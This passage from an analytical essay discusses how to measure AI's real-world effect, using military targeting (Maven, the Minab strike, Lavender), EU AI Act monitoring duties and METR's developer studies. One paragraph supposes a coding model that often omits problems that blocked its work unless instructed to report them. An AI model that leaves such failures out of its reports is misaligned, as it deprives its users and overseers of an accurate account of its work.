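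The counterfactual may also be impossible as stated, because a reduced staff might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets in a day by hand. The Pentagon could answer part of the question by checking its files for whether planners had already scheduled the site for the first day when Maven recommended it. If they had, the recommendation probably made little difference.

The evidence is strongest that **a corrected record** would have made a difference. US officials describe the strike as a mistake about what the building was, and an entry marking it as a school should have stopped the strike at validation. A correction would have removed the apparent reason to aim at the school, but some children might still have died, because the naval base was less than 100 yards away and other munitions hit the compound.

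A full review staff might have caught the error. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike, and a specialist who looked at recent commercial imagery could have seen the playground. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. But they were speaking about many strikes, and this error went uncorrected during the years when the Pentagon had a larger team.

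A slower tempo would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to re-verify the site's record. Commanders might have done so if they bypassed the warnings to save time. But the military had already had years of peace in which to check the record, and according to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database.

Several of these could be but-for causes at once, like the failures behind the Tempe crash. Strong evidence that a corrected record would have saved the school is therefore not evidence against AI having played a part.

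### Humans, AI and speed

Semafor's sources argued in March 2026 that humans, not AI, were at fault because people had made every known mistake: leaving the record unchanged, keeping the analyst's finding in a separate tool and approving the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014, some of which predate Maven. They document flawed intelligence and rushed targeting, so neither problem began with AI.

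This case is persuasive about who made the decisions, but it doesn't settle what difference AI made. A person can make the final decision about a target they are considering only because software put it on the screen. Blaming the analysts who failed to update one record could also make them a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the people who set the pace and cut the staff.

The opposing argument is that AI made it possible to attack so many targets that nobody could check them properly. The invented example below shows how this could happen even if the software makes no errors of its own. A targeting staff has 1,000 working hours. Preparing a target takes four hours by hand or 15 minutes with AI. One record in 100 is wrong. A one-hour check catches 90% of the wrong records, and a 15-minute check catches 50%.

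| | Targets | Check per target | Mistaken strikes | Mistaken strikes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 200 | 1 hour | 0.2 | 1 |
| With AI, same checks | 800 | 1 hour | 0.8 | 1 |
| With AI, maximum tempo | 2,000 | 15 minutes | 10 | 5 |

If the checks stay the same, AI does not change the rate of mistakes, but the number of mistakes rises because there are more strikes. If the commander uses the time saved for still more targets, the rate rises fivefold and the number of mistakes fiftyfold. The commander is responsible for choosing the third row, but could not have chosen it without the software, because preparing 2,000 targets by hand would take 8,000 hours.

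An evaluation that held tempo constant would miss this effect. Letting tempo vary would capture it, but the result would combine the effects of the software and the commander's choice of tempo. Both results are useful, but a military that published only the constant-tempo result could truthfully report that its AI caused no additional mistakes per strike while leaving out the effect of tempo.

Reports about Minab resemble the third row. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and CNN's sources said that commanders skipped verification to save time. Nobody has shown that the tempo depended on AI. The United States also opened its 2003 invasion of Iraq with a very heavy bombardment, long before Maven existed, so political leaders might have ordered a fast campaign and accepted fewer checks even without AI. The most reasonable conclusion for now is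 that the old record and the failure to verify it were direct causes, and that AI probably contributed through speed and misplaced trust, though nobody outside the Pentagon can estimate how much.

### Changes after the strike

Central Command has since changed its software and its procedures together. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg in September 2026, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself.

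If mistaken strikes become rarer, we won't know whether the AI checks or the stricter procedures caused the decline. The campaign's tempo has also changed since the first day, and commanders who remember Minab may be more careful whatever the rules are. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now emphasises civilian protection, so Palantir has a commercial interest in the answer.

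The measurement of harm may be changing too. In *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The official count of civilian deaths depends on people investigating reports of harm, so with fewer investigators it could fall even if the real number of deaths stayed the same. If the assistant helped the remaining staff confirm more reports, the count could rise instead.

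### Patriot missiles and targets in Gaza

Two inquiries into Patriot missile batteries show how useful a published investigation can be. The Patriot is an air-defence system whose software classifies approaching objects and can recommend firing on them or fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

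The British board of inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found several contributing causes. The software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, partly because its criteria covered such missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily consult other units. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

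That last finding concerns what would have happened at a different tempo with the same software. The public has no equivalent finding for Minab. In a separate review in 2005, the US Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, creating so many encounters that even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone.

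In Gaza, by contrast, a change in the rules coincided with the use of AI. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that he was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had earlier said that AI increased the number of targets generated in Gaza from about 50 a year to 100 a day.

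The officers also told +972 that in the first weeks of the war the military had allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier conflicts, the limit had often been zero and rarely reached ten.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. It also said it does not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. It later acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October,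 but said they remained lawful.

If the reporting is right, the two changes would have multiplied each other's effects. Civilian deaths equal the number of strikes times the average deaths per strike. More nominations raise the number of strikes, while a looser limit raises the average deaths per strike and makes more nominations eligible for attack. The total number of deaths is not enough to determine how much each change contributed.

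### Data on individual strikes

American operations in Somalia allow a rare before-and-after comparison because Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept and Airwars of alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
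|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to harm civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about six percentage points, but this could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 17 points. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also loosened the restrictions on strikes by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The figures therefore don't support the claim that AI reduced civilian harm, but they don't show that AI increased it either.

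The analysis also could not identify which strikes had used AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi describes one exception, a 2019 attack near Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. If Shabibi's account is right, the strike would not have happened without Maven's detection, although the commander still chose to attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, and the US military had rejected the survivor's claim.

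To compare strikes made with and without AI, researchers would need the following for every strike, and for every nominated target that commanders rejected:

- which AI functions staff used, and what each one recommended or flagged;
- the age of the intelligence, and when someone last verified it;
- how many people reviewed the target, for how long, and which warnings they overrode;
- the type of target, the casualty limit and the number of other targets that day;
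- the expected harm, and the actual harm as judged by investigators who do not know whether staff used AI.

Even a complete list of mistaken strikes could mislead without the total number of strikes. Suppose investigators confirm 40 mistaken strikes that used AI and 10 that did not. If there were 8,000 strikes with AI and 1,000 without it, the error rates are 0.5% and 1%, so the strikes with AI went wrong half as often. That difference could arise because staff used AI mainly for fixed sites and did not use it to plan attacks on moving vehicles. Rejected targets matter too, because a system that nominates many schools may look safe while reviewers catch them all, but mistaken strikes could rise if the military cuts review staff.

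Official figures provide almost none of this. The number of strikes that used Maven in Iraq and Syria is still classified. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but that total leaves out attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Militaries have a good reason to hide how they find particular targets, since an enemy could use the information to avoid detection. That reason is much weaker for a table of error rates by type of target and level of review, which auditors with security clearance could compile after a campaign.

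If Maven supported almost all strikes in the Iran campaign, even full disclosure would leave researchers with too few strikes made without it for comparison. The campaign had more than enough strikes in total, but distinguishing a 2% rate of mistaken strikes from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 strikes in each group. Researchers could still compare strikes that used different Maven functions or had different amounts of human review, as long as they accounted for commanders reviewing the riskiest targets most carefully.

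A military could fill part of the gap with an exercise using archived target files. It could plant outdated records in some of the files and randomly assign teams to work with or without AI recommendations, with a small or full review staff, and with an hour or a day to finish. It could then estimate the effects of AI, staffing and tempo, and their interactions, by counting the planted errors each team approved. Teams who know it is an exercise may check more carefully than they would at the start of a war, so the results would probably understate wartime error rates. Comparing the one-hour and one-day teams would still show whether the staff can keep up with the pace the software allows.

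## The evidence to require after deployment

Armed forces largely decide for themselves what to record about their AI, and the European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to purely military systems. For many other uses with serious consequences, such as hiring and policing, the Act places duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the *deployer*. Neither the Act nor recent American documents on monitoring require anyone to estimate a system's effect against a comparator, although the Act's incident rule raises the question of what would otherwise have happened in a single case.

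### European duties

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still complies with the Act. The article does not specify what that performance should be compared with. The provider of a ward alert could probably comply by showing every year that the alert is as accurate as it was at launch. That would not show whether the alert saves lives, and stable accuracy could even mean that staff ignore the alert.

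The data may come from deployers, so a provider whose alert runs in fifty hospitals is well placed to compare different staffing levels and thresholds, but the article doesn't require it to ask about either. Sensitive operational data from police forces are exempt, so a provider of face-matching software may never learn what detectives did with its matches.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone died and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure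 or infringes people's rights in several countries.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test, which links an incident or malfunction to a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. The link can be indirect, as when software misreads a medical image and a physician then makes the wrong diagnosis. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting just because a human made the final decision.

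The test is less clear about what to change in the counterfactual. The draft removes the malfunction, while the article refers to a link with the AI system. Suppose a model marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a cancer goes untreated. The malfunction was a but-for cause if a correct reading would have led her to find the cancer, but the system was not one if she would have missed it without any model. Reporting such cases still makes sense for an early-warning scheme, but a count of them would overstate how much harm the systems add.

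The draft also leaves out incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". The provider is the first to judge whether an error was unexpected, and it has an interest in saying that it was. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, so it could hardly have called the next violation unexpected.

These duties are formally in force but may have little to apply to yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, left the start date for Articles 72 and 73 at 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements now start later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring and reporting duties as already applicable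 to some of those products, but it is hard to see how a provider could check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

The Act mostly does not apply to systems on the market before the postponed dates unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a hospital halved its night cover, it would change the deployment package but not the software's design.

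For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, because separate device law covers injuries. That law's definition of an incident includes some user errors, if the device's design contributed to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (summer 2026) notes that the Commission had not yet published final guidance on incidents. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans. Adding a line for the comparator to that template would be an easy way to make the monitoring comparative.

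### American questions and reports

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked hospitals, manufacturers and others how they measure AI devices in use. It covered metrics, data sources, the signs that should trigger a closer look, and the training that keeps use safe. The FDA acknowledged that user behaviour and workflow can affect how a device performs, but it did not ask about a comparison group. The request was for discussion only and closed on 1 December 2025.

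*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It draws on the literature and on three workshops with practitioners, who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. NIST counts field studies as a form of monitoring, so comparative evidence falls within the report's scope. The report identifies gaps and open questions but does not set a standard of evidence.

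The FDA also receives reports of problems with devices already in use. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 such reports, from 2015 to October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of events, and problems with how people used the device made up 7%. Faults in the algorithm and all other causes account for the remaining events, which are between a tenth and a fifth of the total.

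About 16% of the events harmed someone, and another 66% were hazards that could have. Use problems were 4.2 times as likely to cause harm as problems with the device, a category that includes faulty input data. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| Type of problem | Events | Events that caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device, including its data | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 | 10 (56%) |

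Reports of use problems were therefore more likely to involve harm, but device problems still caused about three-quarters of the harmful events. Part of the difference may come from which problems people report. A nurse who misreads a display and corrects herself may tell nobody, while a manufacturer may log every faulty image. The reports also don't include how often hospitals used the devices or what happened to similar patients without them, so they can't show whether the devices made care safer. But if the pattern is real, excluding unexpected user errors in Europe would remove some of the events most likely to have hurt someone.

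### Decisions to make before launch

A better standard would add ten kinds of evidence, four of which the deployer should arrange before launch.

Whoever evaluates the system should name the comparator in advance, in a dated document, so that they can't choose the most flattering one later. In the Polish colonoscopy centres, for example, the AI looked helpful compared with switching it off and harmful compared with never introducing it. Holmes and colleagues propose a "context brief" that records what the people affected care about, which decisions the evaluation will inform, and which questions require observation of real use. The comparator would fit naturally in that brief.

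The evaluation should *test the model against a simple rule*, such as a hand-added score or a map of last month's burglaries. Much of the benefit of deploying a model may come from what staff do once a case is flagged, however it was chosen. Testing the rule on old records takes little work. If it picks almost the same cases as the model, the deployer can save money by using the rule instead. Otherwise, the rollout needs a group that uses the rule, because better predictions may not lead to better outcomes.

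*Shadow-mode data* give the deployer a baseline. For a ward alert, they show how many patients would have triggered it and how many of those the staff reached in time without it. Old records may not show this, because the hospital may not have measured the same things or run the same version. The deployer must also decide what to do when a hidden output suggests that someone is in immediate danger, as happened at Penda before a patient died. A clinician could review the most extreme hidden alerts and intervene. This would make the baseline slightly less like ordinary care, but the hospital could record each intervention and allow for it.

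The deployer should also *set numerical conditions for withdrawal*, because after launch the managers who bought the system have reason to explain away bad results, and its opponents have reason to seize on any bad month. The invented hospital might switch its alert off on any ward that loses its second night doctor, because the alert could cause deaths on some thinly staffed wards. It might also withdraw the alert everywhere if deaths are clearly higher than in the comparison group at either of two scheduled reviews.

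The number of reviews matters because each one is another chance to mistake random variation for a real effect. If a hospital tests its growing data ten times at the usual 5% level, a tool with no effect has about a 19% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit or harm at least once. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each review, but only if they know the schedule. Someone who did not choose the system should have the power to stop it.

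### Keeping a comparison after launch

Few organisations can train everyone in one week, so most launches are gradual. They should stagger the launch in random order. If managers choose the order, the keenest wards usually go first, and their results may reflect their enthusiasm. Choosing the order by lottery avoids this with little extra effort.

A staggered launch stops providing a comparison once everyone has the system, so the deployer should *retain a comparison group* for longer. This group can be smaller than the group with the system. For a fixed number of patients, the margin of error is roughly proportional to √(1/c + 1/(1 − c)), where c is the share without the system. Withholding the system from a fifth of patients instead of half makes the margin only 25% wider.

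On fully staffed wards, the invented alert reduced deaths from 92 to 80 per 1,000. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about these numbers for an 80% chance of detecting that:

| Share without the alert | Total patients | Patients without the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 17,100 | 8,600 |
| A fifth | 27,800 | 5,600 |

With the smaller comparison group, the study takes longer but fewer people go without the alert. Randomising whole wards would require more patients in both designs. Many hospitals would not have enough patients on their own, so providers or regulators should pool results from several. Article 72 already gives providers a reason to collect the data.

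The deployer should *measure each link in the chain* in both groups. For the alert, that means counting the patients who got worse, those a nurse noticed, those a doctor reached in time and those who received treatment. If deaths don't fall, these counts show whether to look first at the model, the staffing or the treatment. The deployer should also measure the work the system creates. In Holmes and colleagues' rail example, one priority is to ask, "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?"

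The deployer should base the main result on outcomes that the tool's users do not produce. This rules out transfers to intensive care and arrests. Deaths and burglaries reported by victims are better choices. If the outcome needs judgement, such as whether a diagnosis was wrong, the assessors should not know who used the system, and they should see more than the notes its users wrote.

### A log of the whole package

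The deployer also needs a *dated log* of model versions, instructions, thresholds, staffing and rules. Suppose deaths at the invented hospital rise in June, and its log for the spring reads:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 April | New version of the model |
| 2 May | Alert threshold raised from 10% to 15% |
| 19 May | Second night doctor leaves and is not replaced |
| 1 June | Nurses must call a doctor within ten minutes of every alert |

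Because the log records more than model versions, the evaluator can partly test four explanations instead of suspecting only the April update. Losing the night doctor should raise deaths at night but not by day. Raising the threshold should mainly affect patients who score between 10% and 15%. The ten-minute rule should matter most on wards with many alerts. If deaths rose equally in all these groups, and also rose in the comparison group, the cause is probably something outside the package.

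The log should include the system's instructions because they can change what the system does while the model stays the same. For example, a coding model might often fail to mention problems that blocked its work, such as a missing file, but fail much less often when its instructions tell it to report them.

Suppose a software company adopted this model in November, and its supplier added such instructions in December. A log of model versions would show no change in December. If the programmers began finding fewer hidden failures that month, their manager might credit a new checklist for reviewing code. She might then rely on the checklist with another tool that uses the same model without the instructions, where the omissions would be more common. Suppliers therefore need to tell customers when they change the instructions, because customers often can't see them.

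The last requirement is *incident records that an investigator can replay*. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The European Commission's draft gives examples such as changing log files, overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools. The rule applies only to providers, but deployers should also preserve their rotas, internal messages and written procedures, since these may be the only evidence about the human process.

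Many organisations use models that run on a supplier's computers, and suppliers retire old versions. If the supplier retires a version before an investigation, nobody can replay the event with the model that was involved. The contract should require the supplier to keep the version available, at least to investigators, for as long as someone could bring a legal claim.

### Rare harms, ethical limits and secrets

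For an office that uses AI to summarise its meetings, a log and a way to report mistakes are probably enough. An organisation whose system can contribute to a death, a wrongful arrest or the loss of a job should start from the full standard and, if it omits any part, explain why and offer a substitute.

One good reason is that the harm is too rare. If nobody dies in 3,000 uses, the true death rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of uses). Comparing two rare rates is even harder. A trial would need more than two million cases in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a risk of two in 100,000 from one in 100,000.

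Regulators should then accept a comparison of earlier steps, such as how often staff catch errors that testers have planted, but only if separate evidence shows that catching those errors prevents harm. They should also require a full investigation of every serious event and of a sample of near misses. In Lyell and colleagues' data, near misses and hazards together were more than four times as common as events that caused harm, so they give investigators more chances to find a weakness before someone is hurt.

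Randomising may also be unethical, but less often than people assume. If nobody knows whether a system helps, a lottery doesn't knowingly give anyone worse care. If there is already strong evidence that it saves lives, leaving a group without it would be wrong, but the deployer can still randomise between two versions, two thresholds or two ways of responding. A police force should not decide by lottery whom to arrest, but it could randomly choose which face-matching requests get a second independent examiner, provided that all requests meet the existing rules on evidence. If even that is unacceptable, comparing cases just above and below a threshold is a reasonable substitute.

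Although secrecy justifies restricting who sees the data, they should still be collected, and the public should still get answers to at least the basic questions about AI's effect. The missing strike data from Iran and Somalia leave such questions unanswered. Before they see the results, auditors with security clearance should publish a list of the figures they will report, so that nobody can drop the embarrassing ones.

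### Cost, delay and changing models

The strongest argument about the burden of a comparison concerns the patients who go without the alert. If the invented alert really saves 12 lives per 1,000, about 67 of the 5,600 patients in the comparison group would die when the alert would have saved them. The group must therefore be as small as practical, and the trial should have conditions for ending early if the benefit is clear, as well as conditions for withdrawing the alert. But without a comparison, the hospitals would not know whether the alert worked. If it instead caused 4 deaths per 1,000, as in the example of thinly staffed wards, launching it everywhere would kill people for years, and the managers might see only the usual variation in the death rate.

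A small organisation, such as a clinic with three doctors, cannot afford to run a trial, and requiring one would leave AI to large hospital chains. The clinic could instead keep a log, report incidents and contribute its data to a study that the provider pays for. The provider can spread the cost over many sales of the same system. An independent body should control the analysis, because the provider profits from a good result.

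The objection that these requirements cause delay is weaker when a launch is gradual anyway, because randomizing the order adds almost no time. Shadow mode can run while staff are being trained. A comparison group does mean that some people get the system later, but the deployer doesn't have to wait for the final result before expanding. In an emergency, such as an epidemic, the deployer could skip most of the shadow period and launch immediately in a random half of its sites.

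A model may change several times before a trial ends. The deployer can freeze the version, which gives a clear answer about a model that may soon be out of date, or let the supplier update it as usual and compare whichever version is current with no model. The second trial tests the use of a changing product, which is closer to what the deployer is buying, but a good average result could hide one harmful version. The deployer can reduce this risk by running each new version in shadow mode beside the old one and examining the cases where their outputs differ before staff see the new version's outputs. Methods that reuse earlier trial data can reduce the number of new patients needed.

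Keeping a comparison group makes frequent updates easier to evaluate, because every version can be compared with the same group. The process often changes more slowly than the model, so findings about staffing and response times may also stay useful after the software is replaced. If a hospital learned in 2024 that its doctors arrived too late, it would not need to repeat the whole trial in 2026 to know that a better prediction could not fix the delay.

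### When people refuse to work without AI

The comparison group can disappear even if an organisation wants to keep it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it studied programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it took 246 tasks from 16 programmers and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster, so users' impressions are a poor substitute for a comparison.

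METR began a larger study with newer tools in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR explained why the design had stopped working. More programmers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to accept the restriction. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

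| Participants in the later study | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first study | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were likely to be those for which AI helped most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest, so her total falls from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If she withholds four of the tasks that AI would speed up, the study contains only six tasks, and AI reduces their total from 60 hours to 55, a saving of 8%. Random assignment within the study would correctly estimate the 8% saving on those six tasks, but that figure understates the 25% saving across her whole job.

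However, people's refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it helps them much. The programmers in the first study thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. People may prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant, or because they are out of practice without it. Lost skills would also distort the comparison for anyone who agreed to work without AI.

METR's alternatives included shorter, more intensive experiments and data on how programmers ordinarily work. An employer can also ask staff to list all their coming tasks before the random draw, so that analysts can see which ones go missing, and can pay people properly for the inconvenience. Another option is to give everyone the existing model and randomise access to the new one. Staff are more likely to accept this, but it measures the benefit of the upgrade, not of having AI at all.

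Hospitals and police forces can assign cases to staff, so they have less trouble with people withholding tasks. But a doctor in the group without AI can still consult a chatbot on her own phone. If many do, the trial compares an official tool with an unofficial one and will probably understate the effect of AI. Managers should ask about this in an anonymous survey, since doctors may not admit to breaking a rule. It is easiest to create a group that really works without AI before a tool arrives, because staff don't yet have one to give up.
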